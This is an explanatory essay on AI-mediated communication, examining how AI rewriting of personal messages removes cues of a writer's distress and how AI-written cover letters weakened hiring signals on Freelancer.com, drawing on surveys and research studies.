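# When AI help with self-presentation misleads the people who rely on a user's signals

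## How AI help with a message can mislead its reader

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system changes, extends or writes a message on the sender's behalf. For example, someone might paste a curt email into ChatGPT and ask for a friendlier one, tap "rewrite" in a messaging app, or accept a reply their phone suggests. The message goes out under the sender's name, and the reader usually cannot tell which words the AI wrote.

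The standard definition of AI-mediated communication comes from Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), which described an intelligent agent that pursues a person's goals in communicating by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" for them. The term is slightly older. Lecture slides by Naaman also credit a similar wording to a 2019 study of Airbnb host profiles that he and Hancock both worked on. The definition predates ChatGPT, but Farooq, Khan and Raza still rely on it in their interviews with teachers in Pakistan for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026).

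AI help with a message involves three parties. The sender wants to say something and come across in a certain way. The assistant works on the message at the sender's request. The recipient reads the result and relies on it to judge what the sender is like or can do. A conversation between one person and a chatbot falls outside the definition because the chatbot represents nobody else. Recipients give the assistant no instructions and often do not know it was involved. Hancock and colleagues noted that senders mostly do not disclose the AI's part, so the recipient presumably takes the message for the sender's own work.

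Their paper also lists ways in which such systems differ. The two most relevant here are magnitude, which is how much of the message the AI changes, from a corrected spelling to a whole new text, and the goal, which might be to sound clear, attractive, trustworthy or dominant. People widely accept AI that makes a message clearer, such as autocorrect or machine translation. Hancock and colleagues thought it much less certain that people would accept AI that helps with self-presentation, which means shaping the impression others form of them. Polishing is using AI to change the correctness, tone or content of one's own message before sending it. A single request to polish a message can both make it clearer and change the impression it gives of the sender.

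### One message in three versions

Suppose that a woman who is unwell has to cancel a Sunday visit to her mother. She types: "cant make sunday, havent slept, everything feels pointless, sorry again". Before sending it she asks an assistant for help. Depending on what she asks for, and on how the assistant takes the request, her mother might receive any of these:

- **Version A** corrects only the spelling: "Can't make Sunday, haven't slept, everything feels pointless, sorry again."
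- **Version B** is true but calm: "I can't make it on Sunday, sorry. I haven't slept well and I need a quiet day."
- **Version C** is false: "I can't make it on Sunday, sorry! It's been a busy week, but I'm feeling great."

Version A gives the mother nearly all the information in the draft. She learns that her daughter is not sleeping and that life feels pointless to her, and the word "again" reminds her that this is not the first apology. But the version corrects the dropped apostrophes and lower-case letters, which can suggest that someone is typing with little energy. Such features are cues, meaning that they carry information about the writer even though she did not put them there to inform anyone. Correcting them removes a small warning if the daughter normally writes in full sentences, but no useful information if she always texts that way.

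The mother would probably conclude from Version B that her daughter is tired and will be better after a rest. Every statement in it is true, or close enough, but a mother who reads "I haven't slept well and I need a quiet day" will wrongly assume that this is the main reason for the cancellation. The even tone reinforces that impression, since people in a bad way do not usually write so evenly. She might reply kindly and leave her daughter alone until the following weekend, which is sensible given Version B but may not be what her daughter's original message called for.

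Version C gives the mother two false beliefs, one about the week and one about how her daughter feels. It may also undo a true belief, because a mother who had begun to worry after the last cancellation now has her daughter's word that all is well. If the truth comes out later, she can point to the sentence that was a lie, which she could not do with Version B.

Versions B and C change about the same number of words, so the amount of change does not distinguish them, nor does it distinguish harmless rewrites from misleading ones in general. An assistant could rewrite the whole draft in graceful prose and still keep the mention of pointlessness, or it could remove that mention by deleting three words.

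This can happen without the daughter intending it. A request to "make this sound better" could produce either A or B. Hancock and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hohenstein and Jung, which found that a messaging system's suggested replies were overly positive, such as "sounds great!". A tired person who accepts the first suggestion may send a more cheerful message than she would have written herself, without having decided to hide anything.

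The wording of a text matters more than it once did because texts often replace phone calls. YouGov surveyed 2,442 American adults in February 2026 and found that messaging had replaced at least some phone calls for 68% of them and most calls for 37%. On the phone, the mother would have heard how her daughter sounded, but a text gives her only the words, which an assistant may have chosen.

### How common the practice is

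No survey has specifically measured the use of AI to rework a private message to someone close. The newest figures on AI and writing in general come from YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* (2026). The share of Americans who never use AI to write had fallen to 51%, from 60% in August 2025, and the share who use it at least weekly had risen from 12% to 17%. An earlier poll from April, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), is consistent with this decline in non-use, with 54% saying they never used AI to write.

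The April poll also found that people who write with AI use it much more often to rework their own text than to do all the writing for them. About 45% reword particular sentences and 32% revise whole documents or messages, while 14% send documents or messages that the AI wrote entirely and that they have not edited. The last group may be growing, since it was 8% when YouGov asked a similar question in August 2025, but both figures come from only a few hundred respondents.

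In the February poll, 13% of adults had used a messaging app's built-in AI to rewrite or edit a message in the past month, and 13% had used it to draft one from scratch. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, the shares were 22% and 16%. Two-thirds of all adults had used no built-in AI feature. The usage figures are a lower bound because they miss anyone who copies a draft into a separate chatbot and pastes the answer back.

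Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* (2026) gives a much higher figure, stating that 45% of respondents use AI to write or edit personal messages, emails or social media posts. That is probably a share of AI users only. The same percentage appears in Verasight's *At home, people mostly use AI for writing and recommendations*, which reports results from 993 people in the summer of 2025. Only a tenth of them said they did not use AI in their personal lives, so the question seems to have gone only to AI users. Verasight puts monthly AI use at 64% of adults, and 45% of those would be a little under three in ten adults. A reasonable guess is therefore that between one in eight and three in ten American adults use AI for personal writing of all kinds, and an unknown share of them use it for messages to close relatives.

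Examples of such messages are easier to find than figures on how common they are. *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (ABC News, November 2026), an Associated Press report by Albert Stumm, describes a "confession box" that the artist Olivia Tai set up in a San Francisco park, where she invited passers-by to leave their AI secrets. One person had used AI for a breakup text, and another for a letter to a girlfriend's grandmother on her 80th birthday. A third wrote: "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." People who stop at a confession box aren't a representative sample of the public, and the report doesn't estimate how many others do the same. It does suggest that senders feel some unease. Danielle Hass, who studies consumer behavior at Kennesaw State University, gave people short scenarios about AI-written personal messages and found that those with experience of AI felt as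 guilty as those without, and that the guilt came from a sense of dishonesty.

In a 2026 YouGov poll, 28% of Americans said they would definitely or probably let AI handle their calls and messages and reply for them without oversight. A daughter who had set up her phone this way would not see the calm reply before her mother did.

### Why people want the help

Most reasons for getting AI help with a message are ordinary. In the August 2025 poll, 23% of Americans said they were not very good or not at all good at writing. Some people, including those with dyslexia and those writing in a second language, have been judged on their spelling all their lives. For them, Version A removes an unfair disadvantage without giving the reader false information. Tai and Scott Claessens, a researcher at the University of Bristol, both told the Associated Press that such cases could justify AI help even between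 partners. Many people want help with languages. In April 2026, 26% of Americans had used AI to translate text, and another 38% would consider it.

This kind of help sometimes goes beyond correcting errors. A writer who knows little English and asks for a natural-sounding message has to accept the assistant's tone along with its grammar. She may not know the language well enough to notice that "everything feels pointless" has become "I've been a bit down", so it is hard for her to tell Version A from Version B.

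Weak writing cannot be the whole explanation. YouGov's 2026 article reports that the people who write with AI are mostly not the least confident writers, and that in 2025 use hardly varied with how well people thought they wrote. Worry about a particular reader seems to matter too. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) reports interviews in which North American university students went through everyone they had written to about their studies over six months. They had used AI with 62 of 80 groups of teaching and administrative staff, but with only 6 of 30 groups of fellow students. They explained that an email cannot be unsent and that they wanted to look professional to an instructor, and doubt about their own writing underlay both reasons. The analysis covers just six students so far, so the figures mean little outside that group. The pattern is still plausible, and it is awkward for recipients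 because these students used AI to request extensions and explain missed deadlines. An instructor might otherwise notice from such messages that a student is struggling.

Farooq and colleagues cite earlier research with a similar division, in which users of AI writing tools found them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people close to them. Of the thirteen teachers they interviewed, nine likewise took drafts or substantial help from AI for lesson plans, but eleven did not use it to encourage or comfort students.

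Anxiety and privacy are the reasons that best fit the example. The daughter may dread her mother's reaction, or lack the strength for the long phone call that an honest message would prompt. She may already be talking to a doctor and see no need to alarm anyone else. Her mother may be part of the problem. Adults ordinarily decide who hears about their health, and people sent messages like "just tired, speak soon" before software could write them. Without help she might also send nothing, and a calm message at least keeps them in touch.

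*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national survey from May 2026 in which 49% of people who use chatbots thought AI had improved their written communication and 6% thought it had made it worse. The survey did not collect the views of the people who received their messages.

### What recipients lose, and whether the assistant should care

What recipients lose is a factual question, and the answer depends on how much a person's wording reveals in the first place, how much of that survives a rewrite, and whether readers make allowances for AI help. Hancock and colleagues saw two possibilities. Readers might learn that AI shapes the style of messages and stop drawing conclusions from style, or they might keep treating every word as the sender's, much as people blamed the writer and not the spellchecker for spelling mistakes. The mother in the example loses something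 either way. In the first case, a calm message no longer reassures her that her daughter wrote calmly, and in the second, she believes Version B. The loss is sometimes trivial, but it can be very serious when the person is hiding thoughts of suicide. Sophie Rottenberg, a young American who died in 2025, had told a chatbot of such thoughts while keeping them from her therapist.

Whether the assistant should care is a moral question that the size of the loss does not settle. A mother might lose a useful cue when her dyslexic daughter starts using the assistant to correct her spelling, but hardly anyone would say that the assistant had wronged her. If the mother instead lived next door and saw that her daughter was ill, she would not believe Version C and would lose nothing, yet the assistant would still have written a lie for her to read. The daughter asked for help, and she has a strong claim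 to decide what her mother hears. But the assistant received the original draft, including the three words that the mother will never see.

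## What wording reveals about the writer, and what an AI rewrite removes

The mother who receives Version B doesn't see statements from her daughter's draft, such as "everything feels pointless". She also misses the cues in how her daughter typed it, such as the missing apostrophes and the four fragments joined by commas.

A cue is something a reader can learn from that the writer did not put there to inform anyone. It can lead the reader to a false conclusion, but it cannot itself be false the way a statement can. A single phrase can be both a statement and a cue. "Sorry again" is an apology, and a reader who has seen five apologies in a month may suspect guilt that the writer never mentions. Signals differ from cues because people produce them to inform or impress, and they are believable when they are hard or expensive to fake.

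Cues in wording are useful because people rarely control them. Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Keepers*, note that the linguistic markers of a person's traits are often hard to conceal consciously, so psychologists can use them to infer what a writer has not disclosed. Someone hiding a bad week used to have to know which habits of wording gave her away and suppress them all. An AI assistant changes much of that wording whenever she asks it to tidy a message, whether or not she has anything to hide.

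### Features that go with depression and personality

The best-known cue to depression in English is frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". The usual explanation is that depressed people turn their attention inward and go over their own troubles again and again. In *Depression, Negative Emotionality, and Self-Referential Language*, Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues (2019) confirmed the link but concluded that it is mostly not specific to depression. Heavy use of "I" goes with a general proneness to distress. They pooled data from 4,754 people in six laboratories and two countries, so the conclusion does not depend on one odd sample. A worried relative is not making a diagnosis, so she may not care that the cue isn't specific to depression. The bigger problem for her is that proneness to distress is lasting. If her daughter always writes "I" a lot, she can learn little from another message full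 of it about how her daughter is doing this Sunday.

The link is also weak. *Notes from the Underground*, a synthesis of research on the subject, reports that use of "I" has a correlation of 0.10 with depression, 0.14 with rumination and 0.15 with neuroticism, a lasting tendency to worry and feel bad. Squaring the first figure shows that use of "I" accounts for about 1% of the variation in depression. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 53 of every 100 people who use "I" more than the median person are also more depressed than the median person, compared with 50 if there were no link.

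The strength of the link also depends on the setting. Users of Krisenchat, a messenger service that counsels young people, were more likely to have psychiatric symptoms if they used more first-person singular pronouns, according to *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* (2024). These were real chat messages, but the writers had contacted a counsellor and so had good reason to talk about themselves. In *Linguistic analysis of the autobiographical memories of individuals with major depressive disorder* (2018), depressed and healthy people used such pronouns about equally overall. Depressed people said "I" more when describing negative memories and healthy people when describing positive ones, so a pronoun count means little unless the subject matter is known. Nalabandian and Ireland (2019) found the effect for romantic partners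 but not for family or friends. They also warn that language is only modestly linked to depressive symptoms, which limits its use as a clinical measure.

*Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* (2026) reports no relation between use of "I" and depression scores among Turkish adolescents. Turkish speakers can drop the pronoun because the verb ending shows the subject, so a count of separate pronouns misses many of their references to themselves. People who text in English often drop it too. The daughter's draft contains no "I", while Version B contains three and Version C two. A program that only counted pronouns would therefore rate the calm rewrite as more self-absorbed than the desperate original.

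Researchers have found cues to personality of about the same strength. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) checked several of them in 2,348 essays by American psychology students, who wrote whatever came to mind and then filled in a personality questionnaire. Neuroticism correlated with negative emotion words at 0.19, extraversion with positive emotion words at 0.10, and openness to experience with long words at 0.09. PsyPost's *People with depression use language differently*, a popular article by a researcher in the field, states that pronouns identify depression more reliably than negative emotion words do. The student essays give no reason to expect a large difference between the two, at least for neuroticism.

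Software does better when it combines many features. In *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 3,699 autobiographical accounts of happiness and distress. It reached an AUC of 0.789, which means it would score a randomly chosen depressed writer above a randomly chosen non-depressed one about 79% of the time. On the cases where the model was most confident, the AUC was 0.904. Some of this success must come from stated content, because people describing their distress often say what is wrong. An autobiographical account is also much longer than a text about Sunday. *Survey and Experiments on Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* (2025) warns that judging depression from individual posts can be unreliable, and reports that researchers increasingly look at everything a user has posted. Similarly, a relative may have years of messages to compare with the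 latest one.

### What current models change in a text

Most recently, in *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked only to improve a story while preserving its meaning, the models cut contractions by 31% and first-person pronouns by 8.6%, and raised the density of emotion words by 14%. For each of the 13 features studied, all three models shifted the writing in the same direction. Replacing "improve" with "rewrite" in the request made almost no difference.

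The rise in emotion words shows that polishing does not simply remove the feeling from a text. In one story, a writer who has just left school and lost a boyfriend uses long, breathless sentences to describe being "absolutely broken" and unable to stop crying. GPT-5.4 kept both statements but corrected the spelling, broke up the long sentences and changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying". A friend who read the rewrite would know all the facts, but might think the writer had worded them carefully.

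The models also added phrases like "looking back" and removed words such as "because". Van Nuenen describes the resulting narrator as one who has already understood what happened. This could mislead a reader into thinking that a person in the middle of a crisis has got through it.

Telling the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone helped only partly, reducing the average size of their changes by 32%. The instruction limited additions more than removals. It more than halved the surplus of emotion words but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15%. In one case, Claude responded to the instruction by turning a plain anecdote into literary prose.

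Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, likewise found that AI edits of 86 student essays roughly doubled both positive and negative emotional language. The edits changed the meaning even when the models were asked only to correct grammar. One student had argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku's "grammar" edit changed this to a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. However, the models had also received an expert's comments on how to improve each essay, which gave them reason to change more than grammar. A plain request to fix the spelling of a text message is probably safer than this result suggests.

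Emails show the change in tone most clearly. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), AI rewrites made game players' emails more formal and empathetic. Some of the originals were curt and conveyed the players' annoyance after repeated failures. The new tone made that annoyance harder for the recipient to notice, which probably helped some players get the decision they wanted.

Sourati and colleagues found that after GPT-3.5, an older model, rewrote texts, words about death became less frequent in three of four collections, while words for sadness became more frequent in three of the four. These averages can't show what happens inside one message, but they fit the worry that rewriting a distressed person's message may keep the sadness and lose the alarming part.

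### How much software can still infer about the writer

Sourati and colleagues also measured the loss directly in a 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* study. The study covers seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts, but about 780,000 of those belong to a separate analysis of whether writing has become more uniform since ChatGPT. To measure the loss, the researchers used texts by people whose traits they knew from another source, such as a questionnaire. The writers had not been asked to reveal these traits, so a program that guessed them had to rely largely on cues. Some writers may still have stated a trait outright. For example, a student writing freely might mention that she worries all the time.

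The researchers trained several kinds of classifier on some of the original texts and tested them on the others. They then had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite the texts using neutral prompts such as "Rephrase the following text", and tested the same classifiers on the rewrites. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier both finds the members of a group and avoids putting others in it.

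| Trait | Chance | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | .514 | .658 | .602 | 39% |
| Empathy | .541 | .657 | .603 | 47% |
| Moral values | .521 | .640 | .578 | 52% |
| Political party | .490 | .664 | .591 | 42% |
| Gender | .495 | .694 | .623 | 36% |
| Age group | .244 | .351 | .260 | 85% |

The score drops by about six points on average, but the classifiers were not far above chance at the start. For personality, they began 0.144 above chance and lost 0.056, or about 39% of that margin. The other figures in the last column are calculated the same way. This is a rough gauge, since F1 is not a direct measure of information, but it shows how much of a weak signal a small drop can remove. The researchers kept only classifiers that beat chance on the original texts, which probably inflates the starting scores a little and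 so exaggerates the loss.

The large loss for age is weak evidence about private messages, because the figures for age, gender and party come from speeches in the US Congress. The personality scores come from student essays, which are closer to how people write to someone they know. Neuroticism is the personality trait closest to distress, and its score fell from .618 to .556 against a chance level of .501, a loss of about 53% of the above-chance score. But neuroticism is a lasting trait, and nobody in the study was known to be in distress when writing. The three models are also several generations old. Van Nuenen's results suggest that newer models still change the relevant features, but those results do not show how well a classifier could infer personality from the rewrites.

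Classifiers got worse at spotting neurotic writers after the AI rewrite, even though the correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words barely changed, from 0.190 to 0.199. This is probably because the classifiers had learned from unpolished texts and the researchers did not retrain them. Some of the information was probably still there in a form the classifiers could not use. The test is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a reader who judges a polished message by the standards of unpolished ones, but a less reliable measure of how much information is permanently lost.

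Some of the reported losses are also small. Sourati and colleagues count a link as lost when it stops being statistically significant. By that standard, the link between extraversion and pronoun use was lost, though the correlation only fell from 0.064 to 0.055. The link between gender and negative emotion words shrank by almost two-thirds, which is a clearer example of a cue disappearing.

*Secret Keepers*, published two years earlier by an overlapping team, had reached a milder verdict. It used most of the same texts, an older version of Llama and two prompts. It found the same average fall of six points but called the reduction slight, because few individual classifiers got significantly worse. The proportion that did was highest for gender, at 31%, followed by empathy, at 25%. Both verdicts can be right, because the cues were weak to begin with and even a small loss is a large fraction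 of the information they offered.

### Whether the writing still identifies its author

A relative does not judge a message against the average person. She compares it with how this particular person usually writes, and for that the messages need a recognisable personal style. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested whether such a style survives AI rewriting. They trained programs to tell authors apart from their original writing, had an assistant rewrite other messages by the same people, and checked whether the programs could still name the author. They call the loss the Idiolect Erasure Rate, an idiolect being one person's way of using language:

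IER = acc(f(x), a) − acc(f(g(x)), a)

Here x is the set of messages, a is their true authors, g is the assistant that rewrites them, and f is the program that guesses who wrote them. The function acc gives the percentage of correct guesses. An IER of 20 means the program identifies the right author 20 percentage points less often after the rewrite.

The main program, a style-sensitive neural model called LUAR, correctly identified who wrote personal blog posts 81.5% of the time. After a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrote the posts for clarity and professionalism, accuracy fell 66.5 points to 15%. Random guessing among the 50 bloggers would be right 2% of the time. For emails from the energy company Enron, with 20 possible authors, accuracy fell 52.5 points, from 71.3% to about 19%. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash lowered accuracy by 52 to 61 points on the same two collections, so the effect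 is not limited to the small model.

LUAR lost only one point on news articles, which is within the margin of chance. Each journalist in the collection covered a fixed topic, so the program could identify the writer from the article's subject, which the rewrite didn't change. A simpler program that relied on word and letter patterns lost ten points on the same articles. The contrast illustrates the difference between stated content and cues, since the assistant kept the journalists' subjects but changed how they wrote about them.

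Lighter help did much less damage. When the assistant corrected only grammar and spelling, the simpler program lost 5 points on blogs, compared with 38.5 after a full rewrite. On emails it lost 3.7 points, which could be chance. With a conventional grammar checker, which does not compose new sentences, LUAR lost 15 points on blogs. These results support the view that Version A leaves most of the daughter's style in place, although 15 points is more than one might expect from corrections alone.

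Telling the assistant to keep the author's voice again helped only partly. It reduced the loss for the simpler program, but most of the style that LUAR had used to recognise people still disappeared. In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify every author, but with rewritten posts the success rate levelled off at about half as more posts were added. *Secret Keepers* had found that rewriting harmed fewer classifiers when they could read all of a person's essays together, but that comparison covered only 57 authors. On the present evidence, a relative who has many polished messages cannot safely assume that the number of messages makes up for the style lost in each one.

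Malik and Awan did not test whether the style that identifies a writer also reveals distress, so that step is an inference. A mother usually knows who sent the text, but she needs its style to notice that her daughter is writing unlike herself. If the assistant makes texts from good weeks and bad weeks read alike, the change is harder to notice.

### What the loss does to a reader's estimate

An invented example shows how missing cues can mislead someone who reasons perfectly well. Suppose a reader receives 2,000 messages, 10% of them from people in distress. A cue such as clipped, fragmentary sentences appears in 60% of the distressed people's messages and 10% of everyone else's. Suppose also that polishing removes the cue from three out of four messages that had it. The table compares what happens if nobody polishes, everybody does, or only the distressed senders do.

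| | Nobody polishes | Everyone polishes | Only distressed senders polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed, cue present | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Distressed, cue absent | 80 | 170 | 170 |
| Not distressed, cue present | 180 | 45 | 180 |
| Not distressed, cue absent | 1,620 | 1,755 | 1,620 |
| Chance of distress if cue is present | 40% | 40% | 14.3% |
| Chance of distress if cue is absent | 4.7% | 8.8% | 9.5% |

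If nobody polishes, 1,700 messages lack the cue and 80 of them (4.7%) come from distressed people, so the absence of the cue roughly halves the reader's initial estimate of 10%. Polishing reduces the share of distressed messages that show the cue from 60% to 15%. If everyone polishes, 1,925 messages lack the cue and 170 of them (8.8%) come from distressed people. If only the distressed senders polish, the figure is 170 out of 1,790, or 9.5%.

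A reader who doesn't know about the polishing will still estimate 4.7%. She learned to interpret the cue from unpolished messages, in which distressed people left it out only 40% of the time. They now leave it out 85% of the time, but she can't tell this from a smooth message. Her reasoning is sound, but her figure for how often distressed people write smoothly is out of date. Whether real readers correct for this depends on how far they notice or suspect AI help.

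A reader who did know could correct her estimate, but she could not recover the lost information. Her estimate of 8.8% or 9.5% would be close to the 10% she started from, so she would have learned almost nothing from the smooth message. If everyone polishes, a cue that remains is still as strong a sign of distress as it was before. If only distressed senders polish, most of the remaining cues come from people who are fine, and a reader who still takes each one as a 40% chance of distress will overestimate the risk.

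The cue in this example is much stronger than any single cue that researchers have found. Its correlation with distress is about 0.42 before polishing, whereas the correlation between depression and the use of "I" is 0.10. If the cue were that weak, a smooth message would reassure the reader very little even without polishing, so she would lose little from polishing. The example fits better if the cue is a whole pattern that a close relative has learned to recognise over years. Such patterns may be as informative as the example assumes, but no one seems to have measured them.

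### No direct test with relatives or clinicians

No published study appears to have tested whether relatives or clinicians miss distress in AI-polished messages. Malik and Awan leave recognition by human readers to future work, and van Nuenen says it is unclear which of the changes people would perceive. The tests with software could overstate or understate what human readers lose. Programs detect small differences in the frequency of common words that a mother would never notice, so she loses nothing when a rewrite removes them. But she also knows things about her daughter that the programs in these studies had no data on, such as that her daughter uses full stops only when upset, and a rewrite might remove that signal.

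Researchers could fairly easily design a direct test of whether polishing hides distress from the people close to a writer. They could collect real messages from people who had also reported how they felt that day, polish half of the messages, and ask relatives to rate each sender's state. Until someone does this, the claim rests on how polishing changes the text and a plausible assumption about how people read it.

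### Lost cues also protect writers

Some readers have no good claim to the information. An employer or insurer could run software like DepressLLM on someone's messages without asking and act on a guess about that person's mental health. Sourati and colleagues call the cues double-edged because losing them makes it harder to study or support people but also reduces the risk of surveillance and discrimination. Malik and Awan see a similar benefit for people who want privacy or anonymity. A writer can't keep a cue for her mother and remove it for everyone else who might read the message.

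This argument is stronger because the cues are weak, so polishing also prevents some false labels. A program that guesses depression from a few features of style will be wrong about many people, and they have no statement to correct because they never said anything about their health.

An AI rewrite can also give readers a false profile of the writer. In Sourati and colleagues' tests, rewritten texts made the classifiers more likely to take writers for older people, for Democrats, and for people with less empathy than they had reported. Someone who polishes a message to protect her privacy may replace an accurate profile with an inaccurate one. The protection probably won't last against a determined company. The classifiers did worse partly because they had learned only from unpolished writing, and a company with enough polished texts could train new ones and perhaps recover some of the lost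 accuracy. The daughter's mother has far fewer messages to learn from, and she doesn't know which of them an assistant rewrote.

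## Effort as evidence in job applications and colleagues' writing

Employers also judge people from short texts, but they mostly look at signals, which writers include on purpose, rather than cues. An applicant who mentions details of the job in her cover letter wants to show the employer that she has read about it. Since an unsuitable applicant would like to make the same impression, the employer needs a reason to believe it. The usual reason is that a good letter takes effort, and more for some people than for others.

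### Why cost makes a signal believable

In the classic account, *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed that education could help employers identify productive workers even if it taught the workers nothing, as long as it was less of a burden for productive workers than for others. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* sets out a simple version with two groups of workers, for whom a year of education takes different amounts of money and mental strain. Employers see the workers' education but not their productivity.

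The same reasoning works for a cover letter. Suppose ten people apply for a small job that is worth $60 to whoever gets it. Three of them are suitable, but the employer doesn't know which. A suitable applicant understands the task, so she can write a letter that deals with the details of the job in half an hour. An unsuitable applicant needs an hour and a half. If everyone's time is worth $20 an hour, the letter costs a suitable applicant $10 and an unsuitable one $30. The employer picks at random among the people who send such a letter.

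If only the three suitable applicants write a tailored letter, each has a one-in-three chance of the job. That chance is worth $20 and the letter takes $10 of time, so each gains $10 on average. An unsuitable applicant who joined them would have a one-in-four chance, worth $15, and would spend $30 of his time on the letter. He could write it, but he would lose $15 on average, so he has no reason to. The employer therefore receives three tailored letters, all from suitable people, and each hire confirms the belief that such letters come from suitable people.

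Now suppose that an AI assistant writes an equally good letter for anyone in a few seconds.

| | Everyone writes by hand | AI writes for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a tailored letter to a suitable applicant | $10 | about $0 |
| Cost of a tailored letter to an unsuitable applicant | $30 | about $0 |
| Tailored letters the employer receives | 3 | 10 |
| Chance that the employer hires someone suitable | 100% | 30% |
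| Average gain for a suitable applicant | $10 | $6 |
| Average gain for an unsuitable applicant | $0 | $6 |

The employer might as well choose at random. A suitable applicant who still writes her own letter does worst, because she spends $10 worth of her time on a chance worth $6.

A fall in cost alone would not stop the letter from separating the two groups. If it cost one group $1 and the other $3, instead of $10 and $30, the employer could ask for something ten times as demanding and separate them again. That doesn't work when an assistant can write a long, detailed letter as easily as a short one, because the difference in cost between the groups is gone.

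The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued for a similar theory in the 1970s. He proposed that animals' displays can be honest because they are a burden, so a weak peacock could not sustain a large tail. Judith Donath, who studies online communication, later distinguished assessment signals, which a person needs the relevant quality to produce, from conventional signals, which only custom keeps honest. Lifting a heavy weight is an assessment signal of strength, while wearing a gym's T-shirt is a conventional one. AI makes a tailored letter more like a conventional signal. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* connects the biological and economic theories to a real market where this seems to have happened.

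### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs and freelancers around the world apply with a price and a short proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. They had a language model score proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details of the post. The five questions about tailoring counted double. A proposal that the worker had copied almost word for word from an earlier one got no credit for tailoring.

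Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting her price by $26, a substantial advantage when prices ranged from $30 to $250. The advantage came from tailoring the proposal to the job, while scores for clear English, professional tone, and relevant skills and experience made no detectable difference to what employers would pay.

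Click data showed how long each worker took between opening a post and applying. The average was about a minute and a half, but the same worker's proposals were better tailored when she took longer. Hired workers who had taken longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could not see the time but could roughly infer it from the proposal.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added its own tool for writing proposals. By 2024 the same improvement in score was worth a price cut of only $15, and tailoring no longer predicted five-star work. Proposals written with the site's tool scored more than twice as high on average as those from before ChatGPT, and the ones that workers spent longest on scored lower than the rest. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers could no longer tell from the text how long a worker had spent.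 Scores varied more than before, so the proposals had not all become alike, but employers could learn little from the differences.

To estimate how losing written signals affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT, then simulated it without those signals. In the original market, the correlation between workers' signals and their estimated ability was 0.55. Without the signals, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The effect is large because the other characteristics employers could see, such as reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able workers also tended to need higher pay to take a job, so they were at a disadvantage when employers chose by price.

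In this simulation, the employers who read the proposals hire weaker workers but pay about 5% less, and they end up very slightly better off. Workers' total gain from the market drops by 4%, and the loss falls especially on the able ones.

Nobody measured ability directly. The model estimates it from workers' prices and the time they spent, assuming that able workers find it easier to write a good proposal. The 0.55 correlation therefore depends partly on the theory it is meant to illustrate. The fall from $26 to $15 is the firmer result because it doesn't depend on the model.

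### What happened when the site introduced its tool

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million applications from the months around the tool's launch on 19 April 2023. The applications were for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers could not see who had used it. The study measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post.

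Because only workers on paid plans gained access, the researchers could use a difference-in-differences design. It compares the change among workers who gained access with the change among those who did not, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers who had sent the most generic letters improved most, which narrowed the gap between good and poor letter-writers. Access may also have raised a worker's chance of a callback, meaning a private chat with the employer, by about 5%, but that result did not hold up in the researchers' robustness checks.

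For the market as a whole, they had to use a simpler before-and-after comparison. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The link between callbacks and reputation, a score summarizing a worker's past reviews, grew by 22%. Other changes that spring could have contributed, notably the release of GPT-4 in March, but the decline appeared in the first month after the launch and lasted. It was steeper among employers who had hired on the site before (51%) than among those who had not (29%), perhaps because experienced employers knew what letters used to look like.

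Even so, the proportions of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project did not visibly change, nor did the prices workers asked for or the pay they received.

### Why the simulation looks worse than the rollout

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the share of jobs that led to a hire also fell by just 1.5%, and the large changes were in who got the work. Cui and colleagues counted hires and completed projects but did not measure the hired workers' ability, so they could have missed a shift toward weaker workers.

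The simulation is also more extreme than the rollout, because it removes written signals entirely. After the launch, workers used the site's tool for only 17% of letters, and employers still gave some weight to tailoring when choosing whom to contact. The simulation compares two markets that have had time to settle, while the rollout data end five months after the launch. It also holds everything except the signals constant, whereas in the real market AI may have helped some workers do the job better as well as apply for it.

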